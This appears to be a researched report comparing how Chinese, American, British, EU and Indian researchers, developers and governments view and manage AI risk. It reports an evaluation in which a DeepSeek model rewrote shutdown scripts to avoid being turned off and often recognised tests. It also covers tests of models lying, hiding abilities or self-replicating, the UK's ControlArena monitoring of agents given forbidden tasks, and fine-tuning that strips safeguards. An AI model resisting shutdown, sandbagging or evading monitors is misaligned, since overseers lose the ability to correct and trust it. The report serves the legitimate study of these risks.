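| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 AI authors worldwide, 15% of those reached | How probable is it that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | Median 5%, mean 16% |
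| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 AI authors worldwide, 4% of those invited | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3% named existential risk |

One researcher could give all three answers. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could truthfully say that strong AI poses an existential risk and still worry most about fake news. The last column alone therefore isn't enough to conclude that the Chinese are far more frightened of AI than everyone else.

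The Chinese and AI Impacts results are closer than they look. When Grace and colleagues asked AI Impacts respondents about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. If a 5% chance counts as a "yes", the two results differ by only about ten percentage points.

### Asia and the West in the AI Impacts survey

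Grace and colleagues found that the median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment was 10% among respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia and 5% among those who had done so in North America or Europe.

This is weak evidence about China. Asia includes India, Japan and South Korea, and a graduate of Peking University who works at Stanford counts as Asian here but as American under the employer rule. People also tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% straight to 10%.

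Changing the question's wording had as large an effect as region. A randomly chosen group of respondents estimated the chance that "human inability to control" advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. Their median was 10%, although the question covered only one way AI could cause such an outcome. The regional gap disappeared when respondents estimated the chance that AI that outperforms people would have extremely bad long-run effects, with a median of 5% for every region. For extremely good effects, the median was 15% among those who had studied in Asia and 10% among the others.

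Respondents educated in Asia also expected AI to outperform people at every task 11 years sooner than other respondents did. The gap was larger in an earlier survey quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), in which Asian respondents expected such AI in 30 years and North Americans in 74.

Zeng and Sun suggest that Chinese scholars may expect strong AI later than foreign scholars do, but their figures do not show this. They note that 89% of their respondents chose "after 2120" or an earlier date, whereas an earlier survey abroad had put the 90% mark at around 2109. Because "after 2120" has no end date, the 89% includes everyone who picked any date. The most popular single answer was 2050.

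### How recruitment changes the answer

Estimates of extinction risk from AI can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard University event before it began and found a mean estimate of 50.5%, against 16.2% for a similar question in the AI Impacts survey. The audience had chosen to attend and had thought about the subject far more than most AI researchers. Slightly different wording and two more years of AI progress may also have contributed to the gap. Still, if the event had been held in Beijing, readers could easily have mistaken the high estimate for a Chinese trait.

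Zeng and Sun had a similar problem, since an open link passed among friends tends to reach people who already care about the subject. Most of their respondents did not work in AI, and this group was more likely to see an existential risk than those who did. But about 72% of the 63 respondents with honours from Chinese AI and computing bodies, whom the organisers had invited, also saw an existential risk. With so few people, that is not meaningfully different from the 68% overall.

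Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers object to how AI Impacts framed its survey questions and to the group's funding links. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking experts for a probability hides how uncertain they are.

Grace replies in *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, that respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median of 5%. This is a good answer to the charge that people already worried about AI produced the result, but a weaker one to the charge that the question itself led respondents to a number. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events.

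Asian-educated researchers were somewhat less likely than average to answer the AI Impacts survey. Grace infers that a fully representative sample would have been slightly more worried.

Newer studies have not filled the gap on China. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts, but of the 211 who gave a region, only 17 were in Asia, compared with 167 in North America and Europe. O'Donovan and colleagues' survey included about 300 respondents working in China, enough for a rough comparison with other countries, but the study compared worries by gender, employer and attitudes to AI, not by country. The survey was also available only in English.

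Results from 2026 can look more alarming because they concern a disaster far smaller than extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by the end of 2050.

### What Chinese scientists argue

Surveys give numbers but little of the reasoning behind researchers' answers. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* sets out the arguments of three prominent scientists, drawn mostly from speeches and articles in Chinese.

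Huang Tiejun, a professor at Peking University and chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has written since 2015 about machines that surpass the human brain. He argues that such machines can work without stopping, cooperate in any number and improve themselves. In 2024 he forecast that within 20 years AI would do anything people can do, only much faster. He distinguishes sudden dangers, such as the first atomic bomb, from slow ones that are hard to measure, such as pollution from fertiliser. He thinks the flood of poor AI-generated text is one of the slow dangers.

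Huang signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Two years later he argued for strengthening defenses rather than limiting capabilities, comparing the two to a shield and a spear. He did not withdraw his support for the pause, but the two positions are hard to reconcile. His academy has produced little safety research, so most of the work on such defenses is done elsewhere.

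Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, thinks safety and capability should improve at the same rate. He calls this the "45-degree law", after the line it would make on a graph. Basic training would first make a system roughly aligned, other techniques would let people intervene in it, and at the highest level the system would examine its own values and actions. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* objects that some parts of this scheme, such as overseeing systems more capable than people, are research goals and not working methods. Zhou's laboratory does carry out a good deal of safety research, though.

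Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, thinks a machine needs some freedom and initiative to become intelligent, so people cannot make it obey completely. He therefore sees a conflict between intelligence and obedience that Zhou's law leaves out. If he is right, capability and control cannot simply rise together, because some of the capability comes from giving up control.

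Zhang also dates the danger earlier than Huang does. In 2022 he said people had "already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary", meaning that nobody could reliably direct neural networks even then. He worried about biased algorithms and fraud with fake video, and dismissed the idea of people misusing AI to make weapons. He proposed a new generation of AI that would combine learning from data with explicit knowledge. He has since warned that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. Zhang is also chief scientist at RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the problem.

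Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes a speech that Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave at that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, three months after he briefed the Politburo on AI. Zheng argued that AI was beginning to improve itself, and that once it ran its own training it could develop beyond what people could predict or control. He added that rapid deployment might give a company or country a temporary advantage but would probably weaken human oversight. This is hard to reconcile with Huang's advice to keep sharpening the spear. However, only one of Zheng's slides covered safety, and he does not appear to have spoken publicly about frontier risks before.

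Andrew Yao's reasoning is harder to separate from his co-signatories'. At a scientists' meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, he signed a statement saying that some AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. It called for developers to prove their systems safe, for red lines that outsiders could verify, and for research on systems that are safe by design. Yao evidently wants firmer limits than a promise that safety will keep pace. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American group that campaigns on extinction risk, counts Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng among those concerned that superhuman AI could be deadly.

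Other Chinese scientists think people expect too much of AI. Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, complains that enthusiasts generalise from isolated successes, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism*. Song-Chun Zhu, who directs a state-backed programme to build human-level AI, describes the field as "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance". A scientist who thinks large models are overrated has less reason to fear that they will soon be dangerous, though neither remark means that superintelligence would be safe.

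### What Western researchers argue

Western researchers' views vary even more widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Yann LeCun, who considers the chance of an AI catastrophe effectively zero, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist in Kentucky who puts it at 99%. Both work in the United States or have spent most of their careers there.

Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who makes one of the main arguments for concern, warns that a very capable machine may follow its instructions exactly and still produce a result nobody intended. A machine told to reduce hospital waiting times might do so by turning patients away. Grace and colleagues presented Russell's argument to some of their respondents, and 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field. But most did not think it was more valuable to work on than other problems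 in AI.

Sceptics often doubt that AI could improve itself fast enough to escape control. François Chollet, for example, argues that each round of improvement would run into diminishing returns or other limits. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews on the subject with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, most of them from leading American companies and universities. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, a concern close to Zheng's. University researchers doubted explosive growth more than company researchers did. The sample is small, and only about one in seven of those invited took part, so people already interested in the question may be overrepresented.

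O'Donovan and colleagues take a more relaxed view. Because so few respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry, they conclude that researchers tend to regard AI as a "normal" technology and that governments should concentrate on present harms. That is a lot to conclude from one question. In the same survey, 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence, or AI with human-level abilities in all areas, was inevitable, which few people would say about a normal technology.

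### What a signature costs

Open letters are hard to use for comparing countries because who signs depends heavily on who organises them. Concordia AI names eight signatories of the July 2025 Shanghai statement, of whom five work in China, two in Canada and one in the United States. These are notable names from an invitation-only meeting in China, so the list shows that senior Chinese scientists will sign such a text, but not how many would.

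The 2023 pause letter was open to far more people, but an American organisation, the Future of Life Institute, wrote and circulated it. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, says that some Chinese professionals signed. Counting them would partly measure how many had heard of the letter and felt comfortable joining a foreign campaign.

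Signing also carries different risks for American and Chinese researchers. An American professor who signs may annoy an employer or a funder, and President Trump has attacked efforts to constrain AI, but professors can criticise government policy openly, and many do. The head of a state-backed Chinese laboratory depends on the government for money and position, and could put both at risk by calling for a stop to developing a technology that the leadership has made a national priority. A Chinese researcher who does not sign may therefore be cautious rather than unconcerned.

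A Chinese scientist's signature on a statement about AI risk does not by itself prove conviction. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that some experts may speak about safety to be counted among the world's farsighted scientists, and that officials sometimes ask prominent people to repeat a message. But it also points out that scholars have considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled on a view, and that much of what they say about AI risk is in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, so it is unlikely to be a show for foreigners.

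The limits on what Chinese scientists can say about superintelligence seem fairly wide. In February 2026, after another open letter had called for a temporary ban on developing it, Zeng explained to a *People's Daily* commentator why safety should come first. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried excerpts in English under the headline "Better slow than sorry", with a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's. A state newspaper is unlikely to have printed them if the subject were forbidden. It is less clear that a scientist could criticise a particular government project in the same way.

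### How large the national gap could be

On the main extinction question in the AI Impacts data, the middle half of all answers spanned 19 percentage points, while the medians for Asia and the West were 5 points apart. This rough comparison implies that most of the disagreement is among people who studied in the same region. How much respondents had thought about the question mattered almost as much as where they had studied. The median was 9% for those who had thought about it a lot and 5% for those who had done so little.

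The gap between China and the United States could be larger than the gap between Asia and the West, because averaging China with its neighbours may hide a difference. But it would have to be about four times the Asia-West gap to match the spread among individual researchers.

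## What AI developers promise, test and disclose

Leading American AI developers publish rules for handling dangerous models, along with many of their test results. Chinese developers publish much less of either. They may worry less about extreme risks, or they may test their models and keep the results private. Some evidence supports both explanations. Chinese practice has changed quickly since the summer of 2026.

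### The Seoul commitments and the Chinese pledge

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers, including the Chinese company Z.AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable and how they would avoid them. As *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains, these frameworks name dangerous abilities that require a developer to act, for example by protecting the model better against theft or pausing its deployment.

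METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety frameworks in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such frameworks, none of them Chinese. Nine are American-owned, and the others are in Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, although compliance was patchy elsewhere too.

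Seventeen Chinese companies also signed a domestic pledge in December 2024, which covered testing models for weaknesses and being open about what the models can and cannot do. DeepSeek signed it but, according to AI Frontiers, was absent from a second round of commitments. Its absence is hard to interpret because a company can keep testing without signing anything.

American companies now publish how they manage AI risks partly because the law requires it. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to share how they govern AI and reduce its risks, and the European Union's AI Act imposes similar duties, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines approached.

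Chinese companies submit the self-assessments they write for their content tests to the regulator rather than publishing them. In an earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers judged that Chinese rules on content labelling and incident reporting made companies there more accountable than Western ones on some indicators.

### Two frameworks compared

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for three kinds of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), a model reaches the High threshold for cyberattacks if it removes existing obstacles to hacking on a large scale, either by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses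 that matter in practice.

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published the first version of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and the second a year later. The second version sets thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats, chemical threats, large-scale persuasion and loss of control. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line gives early warning that a model could contribute to one. Evaluators place a model relative to these lines by considering where it will run, who or what could cause harm with it, and which abilities the harm would require.

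| | OpenAI | Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | High | Yellow line |
| What follows | Adequate safeguards before release | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment |
| Upper threshold | Critical | Red line |
| What follows | Adequate safeguards during development as well | Suspension of development, deployment or both until the risk falls |

The two frameworks work in much the same way and both cover weapons and hacking, but the Chinese one is broader. OpenAI stopped setting thresholds for persuasion in 2025, and it studies some signs of loss of control, such as models deliberately underperforming in tests, without setting thresholds for them. Neither framework has a category for politically forbidden content, though a Chinese official could try to fit some of it under persuasion.

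OpenAI's rules and the framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI differ most in whom they bind. OpenAI's rules cover its own models, and its managers decide whether to release them. The framework only makes recommendations to other developers, so it would not stop Alibaba, for example, from releasing a model that crossed a red line.

Both also depend heavily on judgement. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that most developers' thresholds are descriptions, such as "meaningful uplift" to someone building a biological weapon, which are too vague to enforce consistently. A few developers use numbers instead, such as xAI, which bases its thresholds on public benchmark scores, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI's newer framework counts an event as a systemic risk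 if it could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This defines how severe an outcome must be, but someone still has to judge whether a particular model could cause it.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic AI risks, concluded in 2026 that American companies' frameworks have "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. American companies have gone further than Chinese ones in writing down their promises, but outsiders often cannot tell whether the companies have kept them.

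### Models that nobody can recall

Chinese developers release many of their best models as open weights, which anyone can download and modify. This undermines much of what a framework would normally require. For example, the Shanghai framework's measures for a model in the yellow zone include checking users' identities and filtering inputs and outputs, but a developer can't do either once the model is running on someone else's computer.

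Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, tried to adapt the approach. They work at Concordia AI and Z.AI, so the paper is the closest thing to a published framework from a leading Chinese company. They argue that thresholds should be lower for open models, because an ability that is acceptable in a model behind a company's website may be too dangerous in one that people can download.

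Tse and colleagues also recommend that developers measure what a well-resourced attacker could get out of a model by training it further, because a small number of harmful examples can undo its safety training. Most users could not do this, but one professional team could remove the safeguards and repost the model for everyone. Among the defences, they favour filtering dangerous material out of the original training data. An attacker cannot recover knowledge that a model never learned, though a user could still supply it in a prompt.

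Under this scheme, a developer may release a green model in full. It may release a yellow model only in stages or to approved users, and it must hold back a red one. If a model turns out to be red after its release, the developer cannot withdraw it, so hosting platforms and other companies would have to limit the damage.

Z.AI followed a similar procedure with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Citing the risk of misuse, it first let selected security partners examine the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Three of the framework's contributors work for Z.AI, so their description of the release is not independent. Still, Z.AI competes on speed, so its decision to delay the release is better evidence of concern about safety than signing a safety commitment is.

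Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This is debatable, because nobody could shut down every copy of an open model that began acting against its users' wishes.

### The Shanghai evaluation

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab applied the first version of its framework to 18 models. Eight were Chinese, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and ten were Western, from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that the lab chose large and small models, open and closed ones, and successive versions of the same model families. The lab also compared standard models with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

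| Risk area | What the tests measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into servers and turning weaknesses into working attacks | All green |
| Biology and chemistry | Fixing laboratory procedures, hazardous knowledge, willingness to refuse | Yellow possible for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models | Most yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure and hiding abilities during tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
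| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to pursue the developer's goal while secretly pursuing another | All green |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents working together to commit fraud | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line. The laboratory was least certain about biology and chemistry. It would need to study more closely how an attacker might use the models before it could rule out that most of them belonged in the yellow zone. It also found that newer models scored gradually worse on safety in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

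Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who writes the newsletter Import AI, concluded from a study by Shanghai researchers that safety priorities are similar in China and the West. He found the similarity notable because their political systems and cultures are so different. The researchers tested for risks involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, which nearly all the frontier safety frameworks on METR's list also cover.

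Part of the similarity comes from borrowing. Shanghai AI Lab cites Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR when it introduces frontier risks, and its evaluation tools include software from the British AI safety institute. Scientists routinely adopt each other's methods, so the borrowing does not make the concern less real, but it does make the study weaker evidence than if two communities had reached the same list independently. More than half of the models also came from the West, so similar results are unsurprising.

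Some shared labels also cover different tests. OpenAI's self-improvement category mainly covers whether a model could speed up AI research. Shanghai AI Lab's test for uncontrolled AI research checked whether a model would secretly pursue its own goal. A model could be rated green on that test and still be able to do much of a laboratory's research.

An update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), shows that Shanghai AI Lab continued the work rather than doing it once to impress foreigners. The lab introduced harder hacking scenarios, examined how agents go wrong as they add to their own memories and tools, and tested ways to reduce the risks. It covered five areas this time, leaving out biology and chemistry as well as collusion.

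Clark's reading is persuasive for Shanghai AI Lab, but the lab is state-backed and was mostly testing other developers' models. Its work does not show what Alibaba or DeepSeek tested before release.

### How often Chinese developers publish results

SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, looked for safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match published results to only 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had a result at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The remaining 13 presumably came with some safety information but no model-specific result.

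The 3.6% figure probably understates disclosure for the most capable models. The nine companies released an average of 95 models each, and many must have been small, specialised or slightly revised. A developer has little reason to check whether a small translation model can help make a biological weapon. The count also goes back to 2021, before most tests for frontier risks existed. It would be more useful to know how often each company published results for its most capable model of the year.

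Late publication is harder to excuse, especially for open models. A hospital that downloads a model and learns about a weakness three months later may already have built the model into its systems, and the developer cannot recall it.

SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese companies, so its figures do not measure how far those companies lag behind Western ones. A fair comparison would apply the same rules to every model from Google, Meta and Mistral, including minor models, and would probably find many without safety results. The difference is easier to see among leading models. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report that discussed two models more capable than its Claude Mythos 5. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk that its models would tamper with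 an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low".

Not all Western companies are so open. The Future of Life Institute sent a survey to nine companies for its summer 2026 index, and four did not reply. Two were Chinese (Alibaba and DeepSeek), one was American (xAI) and one was French (Mistral), according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

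Chinese companies also run or take part in tests that the public hears little about. In 2025 the *South China Morning Post* reported, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek had tested its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. There is firmer evidence of such testing at CAICT, a government think tank that works with an industry alliance to bring companies into its safety tests. CAICT has found high risks in Chinese models but anonymises most of the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so a company can learn that its model failed without its customers finding out.

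### New disclosures in autumn 2026

DeepSeek made its most substantial disclosure in November 2026, when Concordia AI published an evaluation that DeepSeek had commissioned. The two had agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not review or veto the findings. The evaluation, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), covers cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. All of these except manipulation would fit easily into an American company's report, and OpenAI used to track manipulation too.

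Concordia AI found that DeepSeek's model had less dangerous capabilities than the best open and closed models in all five areas. The model could help people find and exploit software weaknesses but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target on its own. It did better than human baselines on some biology tests and could help with laboratory problems or interpreting DNA sequences.

The model's safeguards were weaker than this suggests. When Concordia AI adapted its attacks to get around them, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding external guardrails, which check requests and answers, recovered 18 to 47 points, but people who download the model can run it without them.

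In the relevant loss-of-control tests, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off 40% of the time without guardrails and 12% of the time with them. Concordia AI advises caution because the model often identified such tests as tests. The model also showed little ability to copy or improve itself, which limits what it could do after avoiding a shutdown.

Concordia AI tested the DeepSeek model through an online interface. Its framework with Z.AI calls for full access to the weights of open models and for tests of what happens when attackers retrain those models. The DeepSeek results may therefore understate what a skilled attacker could do. They also came out more than three months after 13 August, the date in the model's name, so they would have been little help to anyone deciding whether to download it at launch.

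Other Chinese developers have taken smaller steps. In late October Concordia AI reported that Moonshot AI had moved to curb the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks. That month ByteDance's research unit, Seed, announced a department for alignment and preparedness and began recruiting ten researchers, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). ByteDance told Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, that the department would make agents safer and guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These goals are close to the standard American ones. Outsiders will not learn whether ByteDance acts on them unless the department publishes its work.

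Foreign governments can fill some of the gaps by testing Chinese models. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found that Z.AI's earlier GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. But the model also appeared to resist jailbreaks and agent hijacking better than other Chinese open models. Although CAISI works for a rival government, its tests are useful because other researchers can download the model and check the results. The tests provide little evidence of what Z.AI knew before release.

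### Misuse and loss of control on the risk monitor

Concordia AI also tracks changes over time through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, launched in 2025. The platform tests models from 15 developers around the world, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Because it uses the same tests for every company, its results are easier to compare than those in developers' own reports, which often measure different things.

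Concordia AI found that by the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that misuse is easier to train against. A developer can write thousands of dangerous requests and reward the model for refusing them, but it is much harder to write examples that teach a model to accept being shut down in every situation. Companies also have a more immediate incentive to prevent misuse, since a customer who builds a weapon with a chatbot would cause a scandal.

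In August 2026 Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform in July, so changes in the tests may explain some of the rise. More capable models probably explain some of it too, because better hacking or laboratory skills can raise the danger even if safeguards also improve.

The monitor covers Chinese and American developers together, so these trends do not show that either country takes loss of control less seriously. The Future of Life Institute's index points to a problem across the industry. Its reviewers gave companies their lowest marks for existential safety and judged that existing measures would not stop a sufficiently capable system from escaping human control.

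Concordia AI plays an unusually large part in this work. It helped write the Shanghai framework and another with Z.AI, tested DeepSeek's model, and runs the monitor. Its work shows that Chinese developers will cooperate on frontier risks, but much of the public evidence comes through this one small organisation, which exists to promote the subject. Companies that do not work with it may be less interested in these risks.

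### Low concern or low disclosure

Some Chinese companies have clearly done more about AI safety than they have published, so a short publication record does not show that a company cares little about it. DeepSeek paid for an evaluation that it could not veto, and Z.AI held back a model while others tested it. Neither company would probably have done this if it saw frontier risks as a passing foreign concern. Both may also have wanted to reassure foreign customers and the Chinese government in a year of alarming incidents, but a company that acts because others are worried about a risk is still responding to that risk.

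A worried company may have ordinary reasons to stay quiet. Publishing a bad result could attract regulators' attention, help attackers find a weakness, or give a competitor something to advertise. For a Chinese company, a frank report on hacking or biology might also give foreign governments a reason to restrict its models. American companies face some of the same risks, but the law now makes it harder for them to stay quiet.

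Other evidence does suggest that Chinese companies gave lower priority to preventing extreme harm. ByteDance announced its safety department in October 2026, and the Chinese news outlet The Paper described it as the first at any Chinese frontier laboratory, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026). Some companies did safety work without a separate department. But if preventing extreme harm had been a leading concern, at least one of them would probably have given the job to a dedicated team sooner.

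## Priorities outside China and the United States

British and European Union priorities differ too much to be treated as one Western agenda. The British government's main research body concentrates on dangerous abilities and loss of control, while EU law also makes fundamental rights central. Researchers who study India, Africa and Latin America more often ask whether safeguards work in local languages, how AI affects elections, and who does the labour behind it. For some of these communities, the best evidence is government announcements, which are a poor guide to what researchers do.

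### The United Kingdom

The British government gave its AI Security Institute a stronger focus on national security when it renamed the institute in February 2025. It released the institute's research agenda that May, according to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025).

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* covers six areas of risk: cyberattacks, dangerous uses of science, other crime, autonomous systems, manipulation of people, and AI's effects on society. The institute prioritizes harms that could be severe and widespread or threaten national security, especially if the most advanced models make them worse.

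The UK AI Security Institute's most distinctive subject is control, which means preventing an AI system from causing harm even if alignment research fails to give it the right goals. The institute has built close copies of the code and computer systems that leading AI companies use, and released a preview of them as ControlArena. Researchers give an AI agent in these copies an ordinary task and a forbidden one, such as stealing a model's weights or sabotaging safety research, and test whether their monitoring catches the forbidden one.

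The institute has also outlined what a company would have to show before letting such an agent work inside its systems. Its testers must have drawn out the agent's full ability to leak data, its controls must work at least as well in daily use as in testing, and it must have been cautious in predicting daily use from test results. It is difficult to prove that the controls will work as well in daily use if an agent behaves well only when it recognises a test. The institute therefore studies models that might hide their abilities, or misbehave only rarely or after a certain date.

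The AI Security Institute's alignment team thinks no known technical method would be reliable for systems beyond human-level AI. It has started by working on honesty, partly because a dishonest system could sabotage the research meant to make it safe.

The agenda and the software are good evidence that the British government gives unusual weight to control, but weaker evidence about British researchers as a whole. Most of the British-led papers on AI bias in Shrestha and colleagues' sample were about general fairness, yet none of the institute's six areas is devoted to discrimination.

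### The European Union

The EU's nearest equivalent to the British agenda is its code of practice for general-purpose AI, a set of rules rather than a research programme. The code helps developers comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. According to CSET, it lists four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess. They must judge how likely and how severe each risk is, and keep reducing it until it is acceptable. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that they must write scenarios showing how each harm could occur, and look for other risks to health, public security, fundamental rights and society.

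| Subject | British institute | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Own research area | Always assessed |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Own research area | Always assessed, with nuclear and radiological risks |
| Loss of control | Own research area | Always assessed |
| Manipulation | Own research area | Always assessed |
| Other crime | Own research area | No separate category |
| Effects on society | Own research area | Among the other risks to look for |
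| Fundamental rights | No separate area | Among the other risks to look for |

The two lists are nearly the same on the dangers of advanced models, but they differ on rights, which the EU also protects in its rules for ordinary products. The law firm Kennedys describes the AI Act as a scale that runs from bans, through strict requirements for high-risk systems, to transparency duties for less risky ones. Product-safety law similarly sets stricter requirements for companies that sell lifts than for those that sell chairs. Under the Act, a program that screens job applicants counts as high-risk because bias could shut people out of work. Such a program might have no dangerous abilities, so the British institute would have little reason to test it.

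Fundamental rights are therefore the EU's most distinctive concern, but the evidence for this comes from its legislation, and it is harder to show that European researchers share the emphasis. In the count of papers on the uses of AI that the AI Act singles out, no member state led any category outright, though comparing individual member states with the whole United States makes the EU look weaker than it is.

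EU member states can also go beyond the EU's rules. In June 2026, for example, Germany and the United Kingdom issued a joint statement on understanding and managing the risks of advanced AI, which the AI Security Institute published.

### India

India's government wants its safety institute to serve poorer countries as well as India. IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, says the institute will pursue "indigenous research" and approaches to safety relevant to the developing world. The institute connects universities, start-ups, companies and ministries.

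Sources disagree about how far India's hub functions as an AI safety institute. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, described it in March 2026 as already at work. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), an opinion article from that October, called for India to create one. Both could be right if the hub supports outside projects but cannot yet test advanced models itself.

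Indian experts were divided from the start over the idea of an institute. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment found that some saw it as a bridge between richer and poorer countries, while others feared it would be another bureaucracy. Some of those involved in international negotiations thought access to computing power mattered at least as much as safety, which they saw as the main focus of Britain and the United States.

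The projects the government supports show its priorities more clearly. In October 2025 the Press Information Bureau (2025) announced five safety projects, chosen from more than 400 proposals. None of the five is about loss of control. NewKerala's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI with Deepfake Detection and Bias Mitigation* describes four of them. Two detect deepfakes, one looks for gender bias in language models for agriculture, and one tests computer systems for security weaknesses. The fifth, at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kharagpur, detects fake voices.

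IANS's *Govt strengthens rules to curb AI deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Indian government had approved 13 projects by July 2026, all for deepfake detection. That description is probably too narrow. Vision IAS's *Designing India's AI Safety Institute* (2025) mentions eight earlier projects. Five later ones would bring the total to 13, and those five include work on bias and security. Deepfakes are still a clear priority. The New Indian Express's *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) reports that Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister responsible for AI, called them a nuisance that could cause "huge problems in society".

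India took an even broader approach as host of the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The summit's declaration (Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) has seven themes, including skills, wider access to AI, energy efficiency, scientific research and trustworthy AI. On trustworthy AI, the governments support voluntary measures by industry and recognise a shared collection of safety tools and benchmarks. They do not mention loss of control or catastrophic risk.

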